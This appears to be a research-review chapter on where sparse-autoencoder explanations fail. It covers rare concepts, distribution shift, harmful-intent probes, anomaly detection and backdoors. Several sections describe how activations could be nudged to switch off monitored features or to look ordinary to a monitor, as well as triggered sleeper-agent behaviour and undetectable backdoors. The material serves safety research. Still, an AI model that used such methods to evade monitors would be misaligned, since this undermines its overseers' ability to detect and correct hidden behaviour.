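Some activations are hard to explain because the dictionary has no feature for a concept the model is using. Researchers train dictionaries on a sample of text, and an input can fall outside what that sample covers. It may mention something rare, belong to a kind of text the sample hardly contained, or come from someone trying to defeat the model or its monitors. Larger dictionaries and more data supply missing features for rare concepts, but the increases needed are large. Such increases help less with unfamiliar text unless the new data include that kind of text, and there is little reason to expect them to stop deliberate manipulation.

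### Why rare concepts often have no feature

An SAE lowers its average training loss more by learning a common concept than a rare one. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length *s* to the activation on a share *p* of tokens, at right angles to everything else. Without a feature for it, the squared error on each of those tokens is *s*². With one, the best strength is *s* − λ/2, where λ is the penalty on feature strength, and the combined cost of error and penalty on each of those tokens falls by (*s* − λ/2)². Averaged over all tokens, the feature is worth

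*p*(*s* − λ/2)².

A concept that appears on one token in a thousand therefore counts a thousand times as much as an equally strong concept that appears on one token in a million. An SAE with *N* features does best to represent the *N* concepts for which this product is largest, and most of those will be common.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from March 2024. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on its middle layer. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

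To look for a feature for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. A language model labelled these features, and a person judged whether any label was specifically about the concept. They repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each category. They also counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data.

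Common names nearly always had a feature, and very rare ones did not. A name had a 50 percent chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/*A*, where *A* is the number of features still in use. Many features in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a test on 10 million tokens. In the dictionary with 34 million features, about 12 million remained in use, so a name had to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of a feature. When the researchers rescaled frequency by *A*, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided.

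Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*. If a dictionary covers the *A* most common concepts, the rarest of them would then have a frequency proportional to 1/*A*.

The threshold is approximate. A feature that is active on one token in 12 million has about a 43 percent chance of never appearing in 10 million tokens, so some of the "dead" features may belong to the rarest concepts. A combination of other features can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The reconstruction would then contain the concept, but nobody would find it by searching the labels.

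Larger dictionaries reduce this problem. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion features in use to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. They expect that the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and computation grows with the product of the two, so going from 12 million features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation. Some of the added features also represent concepts that smaller dictionaries already include. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, although the two larger dictionaries also had earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

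### Dictionaries trained for rare concepts

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, kept the dictionary the same size and changed what it learns from, which takes less compute than enlarging it. They started with a general SAE and a few examples of the target subject, searched a large body of general text for similar passages, and continued training the SAE on those. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of web text.

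Searching for training text by meaning produced better dictionaries than searching by keywords. Repeated training on the examples themselves improved reconstruction on similar physics papers but worsened it on physics questions in another format, so a specialised dictionary can overfit to how its examples are written.

To check whether rare concepts had gained features, the researchers looked at which words each feature promotes in the model's output. The specialised dictionary promoted a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers than a dictionary further trained on general web text instead. This evidence is indirect, because a feature that promotes a word isn't necessarily active whenever the text discusses what that word refers to.

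They also changed the training objective itself. Instead of the average loss, they minimised

(1/*t*) log(mean of exp(*tL*ᵢ)),

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i* and *t* controls how much the worst examples count. Take four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2. The formula gives about 3.7 for *t* = 1 and 4.9 for *t* = 10, and it approaches the maximum of 5 as *t* grows. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, a dictionary trained this way had a lower maximum error and lower errors on rare words, but a slightly higher average error. Someone who compared dictionaries by average error would have picked the one that was worse on rare words.

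In their most practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier that distinguished professors' biographies from nurses' biographies. It had learned to rely on gender because its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. The researchers removed the features that carried gender and measured accuracy on the worst-handled of the four combinations of gender and profession. The original classifier's accuracy on its worst combination was 24.4 percent.

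| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy after removing features | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, after specialised training | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Once the researchers retrained the classifier, the advantage of specialised training almost disappeared with the full dictionary but remained large with the reduced one, which lacked many features. So specialised training can make up for missing features. But the test is weaker evidence about rare concepts, because gender is a common concept and the researchers used labelled data from all four groups to choose which features to remove.

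The method also needs examples to start from. It can give a dictionary better features for toxic language or for a branch of physics, but it can't find a rare concept that nobody thought to look for.

### When the dictionary meets another kind of text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on a single subject from the start, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. On medical text, these dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same models, across different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features. The specialised dictionaries had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while some of the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text represented the word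 "often" or forms of "get".

A linear regression on the activation also predicted the remaining error less well. If Engels and colleagues are right that this linearly predictable error comes largely from features a dictionary lacks, the medical dictionaries contained many of the features that the general ones missed. The nonlinear part of the error was no smaller, so specialised data did not help with everything the general dictionaries left out. About 94 percent of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and a dictionary that fits these well may fit hospital notes less well.

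A dictionary that improves on one kind of text can get worse on another. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that shows this for refusals. In it, researchers trained two SAEs with identical settings on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small Alibaba model, using 400 million tokens each. One SAE learned from general text, mostly from the web, and the other from people's conversations with chatbots.

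| Training text | Variance explained on conversations | Variance explained on general text |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |

The two dictionaries differ much more on refusal, a concept that matters for safety, than the differences of 6 or 7 points suggest. The researchers computed a "refusal direction", the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and tried to rebuild it from as few features as possible. A single feature from the conversation dictionary came closer to it than 32 features from the general one. That feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The general dictionary's most important features for the task were active on formatting markers and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

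The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations (from before chat training) on conversations rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on general text. The experiment covers one very small model, with one SAE for each combination of text and model version, so a different random seed might change the size of the effect.

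In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) report better results for general dictionaries. They trained SAEs on web text for six base models, which had not yet had chat training, and applied them to conversations. This raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching to the chat versions of the models added 2 to 3 percent. The Qwen models showed almost no increase, possibly because their developers had already included conversations in the base training.

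They also tried to rebuild the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. The best 64 features gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the original, so it captured about a quarter of the original's squared length. Yet removing this partial version from the model's activations made the model give harmful answers about as often as removing the whole direction did. The general dictionary contained the important part of the concept, but it was spread across dozens of features, none of which anyone would have labelled "refusal".

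Of the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless instructions in the chat model, only 5 were also among the best 64 in the base model. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones. If so, a feature's base-model label may no longer describe what the feature responds to in the chat model, even though the dictionary still reconstructs the activations well.

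### Detecting harmful intent in new prompts

People who monitor models want to recognise a concept such as harmful intent in prompts unlike any they have labelled. They can train a linear probe on the activations or a classifier on the strengths of a few SAE features. There was good reason to expect the SAE-based classifier to generalise better, because a linear probe uses every coordinate of the activation and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to do so.

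Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included types of jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The test prompts also included harmless tasks with harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A prompt counted as harmful if the user intended harm, whether or not the model refused.

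The researchers scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. Classifiers with a single feature could not fit the training data. Those with about 20 features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

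A second test shows where some of the loss occurred. The researchers trained one linear probe on the activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. The table shows how much lower the second probe scored.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

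On familiar prompts, the reconstruction seemed to preserve nearly all the information needed for the probe. For Gemma Scope, the loss was 27 times as large on new kinds of prompt. The dictionary was discarding information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but did matter on new ones, so tests on familiar prompts could not have exposed the problem. Further training on conversations reduced the loss on new prompts by only about a fifth.

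Smith and colleagues are unsure why the features did worse. The dictionary may lack some of the concepts that make up harmful intent, or represent them badly. Or "harmful intent" as the datasets define it may not be a simple combination of concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short description of it. The linear probe's success shows that the information is in the activations, but not which explanation is right.

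### Other tests under distribution shift

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. It covered 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Under ordinary conditions, average results were slightly worse when researchers could also choose SAE classifiers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that probes on the activations were better than SAE features at recognising whether a question is answerable.

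For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also used test sets that differed from the training data. Three were in another language, three changed names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tasks about grammar and logic. The SAE classifiers often lost more accuracy than ordinary logistic regression.

One task was to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations, on the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its label, written by a language model, was accurate for English sentences but not for French ones.

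Templeton and colleagues found many features in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the same concept across languages, and even in images. But a reader can't tell from a label written from English examples whether a feature is one of these.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features had caused the failures instead. They had a language model rank the eight features in a classifier by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the score on the shifted data by 0.02 on the living-room task and 0.05 on one other, but the shift had lowered the scores by far more, so the relevant features themselves had failed to generalise.

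Dictionary size, from 16,000 to a million features, made little difference to how well the classifiers worked under ordinary conditions. Across eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer types did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. A post on the same research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. That fits the DeepMind result, in which good reconstruction on familiar prompts didn't reveal worse results on new ones.

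One exception was a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single SAE feature judged the mislabelled sentences considerably better than a linear probe, which had learned some of the labelling errors. SAE features also helped the DeepMind researchers discover that only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions. They removed this difference before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited from the discovery too.

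Peng, Movva and colleagues base their reply to the negative results on this kind of use. They argue that all these comparisons start with a concept someone has already specified. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction can't contain more information about that concept than the activation does, which gives a probe on the activation a built-in advantage. They recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline.

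This is a good defence of SAEs as research tools, but it doesn't make an unfamiliar input easier to explain. A dictionary can suggest only concepts it has features for, and in the headline example the researchers trained the SAE on headlines. The people who most need to discover an unknown concept may have no relevant text to train on.

### Small changes and deliberate manipulation

Someone who controls the input can try to make a feature inactive while the model behaves as before. This is possible in principle because a feature has a threshold that the model's own computation doesn't use. In Gemma Scope's SAEs, a feature's strength is *z* if *z* exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, where *z* is the inner product of the activation with a direction *w*, plus a constant.

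Suppose the threshold is 1, *w* has length 1, and *z* is 1.02 on some prompt. If a small change in wording moves the activation by 0.03 in the direction opposite to *w*, *z* falls to 0.99 and the feature's strength drops from 1.02 to 0. If the activation has length 60, it has moved by 0.05 percent of its length. The later layers receive almost the same activation, so the output may hardly change.

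SAEs that keep a fixed number of features have a similar weakness. If an SAE keeps 64 features, and the 64th strongest has a strength of 0.500 while the 65th has 0.499, a tiny change can swap them. A slight increase in an unrelated feature can also push the 64th off the list, even though its own concept hasn't changed. In a dictionary with feature absorption, a more specific word can switch off the general feature.

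Random changes seldom have these effects, but deliberately chosen ones can. In an activation with 3,600 dimensions, moving in a random direction typically changes *z* by about a sixtieth (1/√3,600) as much as moving the same distance along *w*. A dictionary could therefore seem stable when tested with random disturbances and still be easy to manipulate. Someone who can edit only the prompt has less control than someone who can edit the activation directly, because changing the wording moves the activation in discrete steps and can't reach every point.

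The model's behaviour can also change while the features stay the same. If 64 features are active in 3,600 dimensions, at least 3,536 independent directions are at right angles to all the directions those features read from. Moving the activation along any of these directions leaves the strength of every active feature unchanged. If the movement is also too small to bring an inactive feature to its threshold, the reconstruction stays identical and the whole change goes into the error, which is still passed to later layers and may affect their output.

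A larger dictionary would not remove this blind spot as long as far fewer features are active than there are dimensions, though it would shorten the distance an activation can move before some inactive feature becomes active. More training data would not remove it either, because the blind spot follows from the sparsity that makes the features readable. But this argument concerns points in activation space and doesn't show how often an actual prompt could exploit them.

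The jailbreaks in the DeepMind test are a milder challenge because their writers were trying to get past the model's refusals, not to fool a probe or a feature. The same is true of the scrambled request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused while its attribution graph consisted mostly of error nodes. The linear probe's score of 0.999 is therefore good evidence about unfamiliar jailbreaks, but not about prompts designed to fool the probe. People can also optimise a model's internal activity to look ordinary to a monitor that reads it.

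Joshi and colleagues likewise warn that an intervention that changes refusals on the tested prompts may not change them on new jailbreaks. In the one case where researchers tried more closely matched data, Smith and colleagues added the prompts they had used to train their probes to the SAE's training text, repeating them varying numbers of times, and found no significant improvement on the new prompts.

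## Recognising the inputs an explanation does not cover

An explanation that fails on some inputs is much more useful if people can tell which ones. They can then have the model refuse a doubtful input, ask a person or another model to check the answer, or keep the input for study. Researchers need a separate detector for the inputs an explanation doesn't cover, because a circuit or a dictionary of features doesn't include that information.

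Suppose an explanation covers 99 percent of a million inputs, and a detector flags 90 percent of the uncovered inputs and 5 percent of the covered ones. The explanation then covers about 99.9 percent of the inputs that the detector does not flag. But the detector also raises 49,500 false alarms, more than five for every uncovered input it finds. If only ten of the million inputs were uncovered, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms and find nine uncovered inputs. A detector for rare uncovered inputs therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate.

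Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous input above a random ordinary one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking).

### Warning signals and what they measure

The most direct sign that an explanation does not cover an input is that the circuit and the model disagree on it, because the covered set is defined by whether they agree. Anyone who can run the model can also run the circuit and compare their outputs. On the 26,000 fresh IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, flagging every disagreement between the hand-made circuit and GPT-2 small would have caught about 193 of the model's 225 errors, with about 170 false alarms. It would have caught most of the errors because the circuit usually fails to reproduce them. But this check works only on tasks with a known circuit, and someone must first recognise that a prompt belongs to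 the task.

Reconstruction error can be computed for any input, but in the earlier study of three small tasks, a prompt's error, measured as FVU, hardly correlated with how misleading its features were. The error seems more informative when the type of data changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* examined a general-purpose SAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. As the images became less like ImageNet's ordinary photographs, reconstruction error rose and accuracy fell on tasks that used the reconstructions.

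The share of influence that comes from error nodes in an attribution graph is more selective, because it gives little weight to errors that hardly affect the output. It would have flagged the scrambled request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. However, computing it requires a graph for every prompt, and it would not detect wrongly labelled features.

Researchers can also look for unusual features or unusual combinations of features, which can reveal an unfamiliar input even if the dictionary reconstructs it well.

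### Unusual features in text

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined reconstruction error and unusual features in an "energy score":

‖*a* − *â*‖²/*s* + Σ *z*ᵢ log((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ), summed over all features *i*.

Here *s* is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, *z*ᵢ is the feature's strength, and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active. A feature active on one example in 1,000 adds 6.9 times its strength, while one active on half of them adds nothing. Because the formula treats each feature separately, the score would not rise just because an input activated two common features that never normally occur together.

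It is hard to know what counts as unfamiliar to a large language model, so the researchers trained a small one on children's stories without typos. They then added typos to some of the words and measured how well three detectors separated the altered stories from clean ones.

| AUROC | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
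| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, relative to how much activations usually vary in that direction. It needs no SAE and does nearly as well when the typos are frequent.

The results are weaker for jailbreaks. Suresh and colleagues tested about 10,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and tried to separate those that worked from those that failed. A detector that used only the number of extra active features was right 68 percent of the time. Still, fine-tuning the model so that successful jailbreaks activated features in the same way as failed ones reduced the share of held-out prompts that succeeded from 46 to 7 percent, with no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

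### Unfamiliar images

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE-based detector with seven standard ones on two image classifiers, a vision transformer and an older type of network called ResNet-50. Both sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

They trained SAEs at four layers of each classifier and averaged the feature strengths over the training images in each class. For a new image, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's features and the average for the class that the classifier predicts, then averages the similarities over the four layers. An image that the classifier calls a dog should activate roughly the same features as dog images usually do, so a low similarity suggests that the image shows something else.

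The table shows results for the vision transformer. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the SAE detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of ImageNet images.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, SAE detector | AUROC, best standard detector | Missed by SAE detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.947 | 3.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.981 | 0.961 | 7.7% |
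| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.964 | 0.972 | 15.2% |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.925 | 20.2% |
| Classes close to ImageNet's (NINCO) | 0.873 | 0.872 | 47.8% |
| Classes very close to ImageNet's (SSB-Hard) | 0.726 | 0.726 | 83.8% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 0.924 | 0.894 | 26.4% |

The detector is excellent at recognising images that look nothing like ImageNet, but it often misses new classes that resemble ImageNet classes. Its advantage almost disappeared on ResNet-50, where its average AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.893 for the best standard detector, and where it did worse on SSB-Hard than five of the seven standard detectors.

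Karmacharya and colleagues also tested altered images of familiar objects, such as photographs with added noise or blur. The SAE detector had the best average AUROC on these images too. The corrupted images stood out in earlier layers but largely overlapped with ordinary ones in the last layer, where NINCO images were easiest to recognise. A monitor that reads only one layer will therefore miss some kinds of shift.

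One experiment compared the quality of the explanation on unfamiliar images and ImageNet images. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the labels of the most active features fitted each image. The labels fitted less often on the unfamiliar images, and the gap was larger in later layers. But the paper doesn't report whether the individual images with low similarity scores were also the ones whose labels didn't fit.

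People need to recognise unusual computations, whether or not the input is unusual. If an image classifier is given a picture of an unfamiliar breed of dog, features with labels like "fur" and "muzzle" may still describe its computation well, so it does no harm if a detector of unusual inputs misses the image. A model might also process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way.

### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

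Paul Christiano proposed a method for recognising inputs that an explanation does not cover in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds internally.

His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber replaces it with a perfect fake between two frames, the pictures look the same but for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag the second case.

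Let *f*(*x*) be a number that describes the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. Researchers collect a trusted set of inputs on which the diamond really is safe, and find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why *f* varies as it does on that set. Given a new input *x*\*, they test how fully the same explanation accounts for the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the average of *f* on the trusted set. They can test whether the explanation still applies without understanding it.

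A few trusted inputs might involve tampering without anyone knowing, so ARC proposes a cautious test. Suppose three reasons account for 70, 29.5 and 0.5 percent of the diamond's appearances on trusted inputs, and researchers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 1 percent. They consider every set of reasons that together account for at least 99 percent. Two sets qualify, one with all three reasons and one with only the two common ones. If the diamond appears on a new input for the rare reason, the smaller set can't explain it, and the method flags the input.

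This method can produce false alarms. If 200 harmless reasons each account for 0.5 percent, researchers can leave out any one of them and still explain 99.5 percent, so the method would flag every input. A model that adds numbers using many separate heuristics might cause this problem. ARC thinks the problem is manageable, for instance if researchers make the trusted set clean enough to allow a stricter limit than 1 percent.

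A more serious problem is that good behaviour can also happen for new reasons. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted set, a plan that foils a robber keeps the diamond on camera for an unusual reason, and the method may flag it just as it would flag tampering. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects the camera and the plate through the same intermediate fact, that the diamond is safe, while a robber has to fake each of them. Whether a detector can use this difference depends on the form the explanations take, and ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. It also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible.

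### Experiments with quirky models

Without such explanations, experimenters have used statistics, treating an input as anomalous if the model's internal activity on it differs from its activity on trusted inputs. This test is much cruder than ARC's because it doesn't establish why the model behaves as it does on any input.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from a group that included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from a group that included Bob. They trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with names they had not encountered.

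The variety of names matters because, with only two, a detector could succeed just by identifying which name was in the prompt. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, obtained an average AUROC of 0.95 in an earlier two-name version, which allowed this shortcut.

| Average AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Isolation from neighbouring activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
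| Estimated effects of ablating attention heads | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of SAE features never active on trusted inputs | not tested | 0.737 |
| Activations, with access to unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Detector performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. In Llama, the mean AUROC across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks. It was only 0.49 on questions about the populations of cities and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, although the model had learned to answer both differently for Bob. In Mistral, the mean on the population questions was 0.91. No detector worked well for every model and task, and someone who had tested only arithmetic would have been far too confident in all of them.

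SAE features made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the SAE-based detector's scores correlated at 0.99 with those of the simple Mahalanobis detector, so the two succeeded and failed together. Detectors based on the estimated effects of ablation were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but naively combining them with activations did not help.

The most encouraging result concerns questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. These are like the fake diamond, because the output is the same and only the reason differs. In Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the answers differ, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. It may still have responded to how the model represents the two groups of names, rather than to the rule the model then used.

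Johnston and colleagues describe their tasks as quite artificial and warn that detectors could do no better than chance on real ones.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

The quirky models used their faulty rule on many prompts. A mechanism that operates only on a rare trigger is harder to find, because an account built from ordinary inputs will leave it out. Suppose a model's output is

*g*(*x*) + 10 relu(*t*(*x*) − 1),

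where *t*(*x*) is at most 1 on ordinary text and equals 2 when the text contains a secret phrase. On ordinary text the second term is always 0. Ablating it changes nothing, whichever ordinary prompt supplies the replacement value, so a search for important components will omit it. A circuit that computes only *g* will have perfect faithfulness on every ordinary test. An SAE trained on ordinary text has no reason to learn a feature for the dormant term's output either.

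When the phrase appears in the input, the model's output rises by 10 and the circuit's does not, so someone running both would see the difference. ARC expects recognising a trigger when it appears to be far easier than discovering a hidden behaviour before its trigger has appeared.

There is good evidence for this from models that researchers trained to misbehave. Anthropic's "sleeper agents" act normally until a trigger appears and then, for example, write vulnerable code or insult the user. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic paired a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and built a linear probe from the difference in activations. The probe identified, with an AUROC above 0.99, when the models would misbehave, although the researchers gave it no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.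 Similar probes worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

Anthropic's explanation is that these models represent whether they are about to misbehave along one very prominent direction. This may not be true of a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it, because training a model to switch cleanly between two behaviours may itself create the prominent direction. If so, the test models would be much easier to monitor than models that became deceptive unintentionally.

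The quirky models give some reason for caution. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe, built from pairs of misconceptions and true statements, and it scored only 0.64 in Mistral. Those models were following a bad rule rather than doing something dangerous, so the probe may have been built to detect the wrong thing. But no detector did well when the activations for Alice and Bob were close together. Llama's behaviour on the sentiment task depended strongly on the name, yet detectors mostly failed there, so a large change in behaviour doesn't guarantee an obvious change in activations.

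### Ordinary features from an unusual mechanism

A low reconstruction error shows that an activation resembles a sum of dictionary features, but not that the usual mechanism produced it. Suppose a model checks whether some code is safe and writes a "yes" or "no" feature at layer 20, and a trigger makes it swap the two. The "yes" feature is common and the SAE reconstructs it exactly, so at layer 20 the error is zero and the active features look normal, even though a mechanism nobody has described has made the answer wrong. A monitor at an earlier layer might find traces of the trigger, if the model represents it in a way the monitor can recognise.

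Comparing the model with a circuit would reveal this exchange, because the circuit would still answer "no". The comparison would miss an unusual mechanism that gave the same answer as the usual one, as with the fake diamond. An alarm therefore gives people a reason to examine an input, but the absence of one shows only that the input passed a particular test.

### Planted behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect

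Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a classifier can contain a backdoor that no practical test will reveal to anyone without a secret key. Someone who has the key can control the classifier's answer by changing any input very slightly.

The theorem assumes that the person who trains the model is malicious and that the detector has a realistic amount of computing time (formally, time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model). It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

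How much the theorem covers depends on what the detector can examine. If it can only submit inputs and read the answers, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any model, and the detector can't find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. This version does not apply to interpretability researchers, who can also examine the weights. The stronger version does apply to them, because it covers detectors that can see all the weights and training data. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model built on random features, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. They did not prove it for ordinary transformer training.

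Where the stronger version applies, better interpretability tools can't detect a backdoor unless they take an impractical amount of time or break the cryptography. A defender may still be able to disarm the backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one way to do this, adding random noise to every input, which works if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

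Even a defender who sees the trigger arrive cannot always recognise it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When computing time is limited, defending is strictly easier than learning the function from examples, but it becomes impossible if the set of possible functions is rich enough for their workings to be hidden.

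In both results, the attacker can do more than supply training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can plant a behaviour only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

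This makes it less likely that behaviour a model learns from its training data has cryptographic protection. But Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule behind a backdoor, not detecting that one exists. It also assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which people don't have when a behaviour has never appeared.

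## Proofs that cover every input

Researchers usually test explanations only on samples of inputs, but for a few small networks they have proved statements that take every possible input into account. So understanding doesn't have to be partial, at least when the network is small and its task is exactly defined.

### Picking the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each transformer has one attention head, no multilayer perceptrons and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they answer 99.92 percent of inputs correctly.

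At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4, so a number five below the largest gets about 1/480 as much attention as the largest does.

The researchers used this mechanism to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof combines a mathematical argument, which shows that a certain computation on the weights never overestimates accuracy, with a record of running that computation on a particular model. The number of arithmetic operations in the record approximates the proof's length. They devised 102 proof strategies, of three main kinds:

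1. Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the mechanism.
2. Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. The head computes a weighted average, so its output on a mixed input lies between its outputs on simpler ones. Take the input 12, 30, 57, 41. If the model answers 57 on every input that keeps 57 as the largest number and 41 as the last, and fills the other places from 57, 41 and either 12 or 30, then it also answers 57 on the original. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose the three numbers.
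3. Also use the fact that attention rises with size. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the proof can treat them all as if they were the most harmful of them.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
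| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

If the explanation is that the model outputs the largest number, the proved accuracy of 95.3 percent is a lower bound on the explanation's coverage for random inputs. The proof doesn't establish whether the model is right or wrong on the other 4.7 percent.

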